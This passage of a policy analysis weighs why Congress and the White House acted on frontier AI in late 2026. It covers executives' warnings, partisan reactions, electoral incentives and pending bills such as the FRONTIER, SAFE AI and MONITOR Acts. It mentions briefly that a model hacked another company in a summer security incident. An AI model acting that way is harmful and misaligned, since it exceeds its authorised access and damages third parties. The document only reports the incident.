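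### Did Obama harden Republicans?

On 13 September, the day before Obama's statement, Trump dismissed the warnings and Johnson said on television that Congress should not smother innovation. The statement therefore could not have caused either man's opposition. Obama's remarks to Jeffries came early enough to have irritated both men, but neither position was new. Trump had reversed Joe Biden's order on AI safety in his first days back in office.

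Trump's words suggest that the executives annoyed him more. In one post he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He then compared the danger from AI to the investigations and impeachments that he calls hoaxes. So he gave a partisan answer to an appeal that had no party label. That is some evidence of a backlash, although the appeal may have changed only how forcefully he stated a view he already held.

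Not all congressional Republicans followed him. Thune kept working on his bill. Hawley pressed for a vote on mandatory testing, and Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to take the lead. Cruz was frustrated that he had not reached an agreement with Democrats. If Obama or the executives had turned the party against regulation, at least some of these senators would probably have backed away.

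Republican reluctance showed most clearly as a lack of interest. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, saw no proposal ready for a vote and pointed to other priorities. If Republicans had just hardened their position on AI regulation, they would probably have wanted to talk about it.

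Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER Act may reflect a change in the text rather than a growing split between the parties. He had wanted uniform national rules, and the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Trahan said she was still talking to him. Meanwhile, another Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, joined two Democrats on the SAFE AI Act, which also leaves states free to go further. She gave that freedom as one of her reasons for supporting the bill.

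### The rival explanations

The security incidents are the strongest alternative to the warnings as an explanation for what Congress did. They explain the timing of the kill-switch bill and Subramanyam's amendment, and legislators of both parties cite them. A coalition letter of 16 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also based its case on the summer's incidents and on whistleblowers. It did not mention the executives' appeal as a reason to act, although quoting it would have helped the signatories.

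The incidents don't fully explain the burst of activity in Congress, which came in September, because the best-known incident was in July. Incidents and warnings probably reinforced each other. An engineer's resignation is more alarming after a model has hacked another company, and the resignation gives reporters a reason to write about the hack again. This makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

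Public concern about AI was widespread long before September. It may have made legislators comfortable supporting a bill, but it changes slowly, so it doesn't explain a sudden rush of activity well. In December, *Transformer*, the newsletter Hashim and his co-authors write for, published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. By then, two years before the presidential election, Moran and Trahan were advising their parties on how to talk to voters about AI.

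Electoral incentives explain more of what Congress did. Before the weekend of the executives' appeal, much of the debate in Washington was about data centres' electricity use, and Republicans were eager to show voters that their bills wouldn't rise. On 16 September the House passed a bill on charging data centres for the full cost of the new power they need, while the frontier safety bills waited. House leaders had time for an AI-related bill that week, and they chose the one whose effects voters would notice in their electricity costs. Johnson then planned to send members home to campaign for six weeks.

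Campaign money may have made some legislators cautious before November. AI super PACs' election losses could then have made a tougher bill less risky to support. The timing fits, but so far no legislator has given this as a reason. Donors who opposed regulation also had the president and the Speaker on their side in September, so they didn't need campaign money to stop the Senate bill.

The change of control in Congress better explains the timing of the December bills. From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes, so a sponsor has less need to offer Republicans a weaker text. In September, Lieu privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. The SAFE AI outline appeared 16 days after the election and was still open for comment.

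However, some of the most important changes began before the September warnings and the election. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. By July the sponsors had narrowed the override to three functions, and by December none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws. In a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the June draft, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving it. They had influenced the text by commenting on a draft, which attracts less press coverage than warning about extinction.

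### Bills, executive action and law

By early December, the warnings and incidents had helped to produce several bills but no federal law on frontier AI. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them, which is easy, but committee votes from this Congress won't carry over.

Democratic majorities will make hearings and committee votes easier to get, but the president could still veto a bill. Trump said on 14 September that the government already had enough power over AI companies, and Rozen took this as a sign that Trump would not sign new rules. Overriding a veto would require two thirds of each chamber.

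The executive branch went further than Trump's posts suggested it would. On 15 September, Johnson said that he and the president were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The accord and the executive order followed two weeks later. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". That change by itself puts no duty on any developer. More substantially, the administration's Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

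The timing of these events is better evidence of the executives' influence than anything in Congress. Johnson announced the White House meeting three days after the executives had asked for a slowdown, and action followed within the month. But Hawley said on 15 September that the administration was already testing models informally, so part of the policy may have come before the executives' request. Trump also had his own motive. He had insisted that he alone should regulate AI, and a task force that answers to him fits that position.

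Hashim and his co-authors write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a model's release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A president can change or abolish a task force alone, so developers who hire auditors this month can't be sure the requirement will last. But a licensing law would also bind the next president until Congress repealed it.
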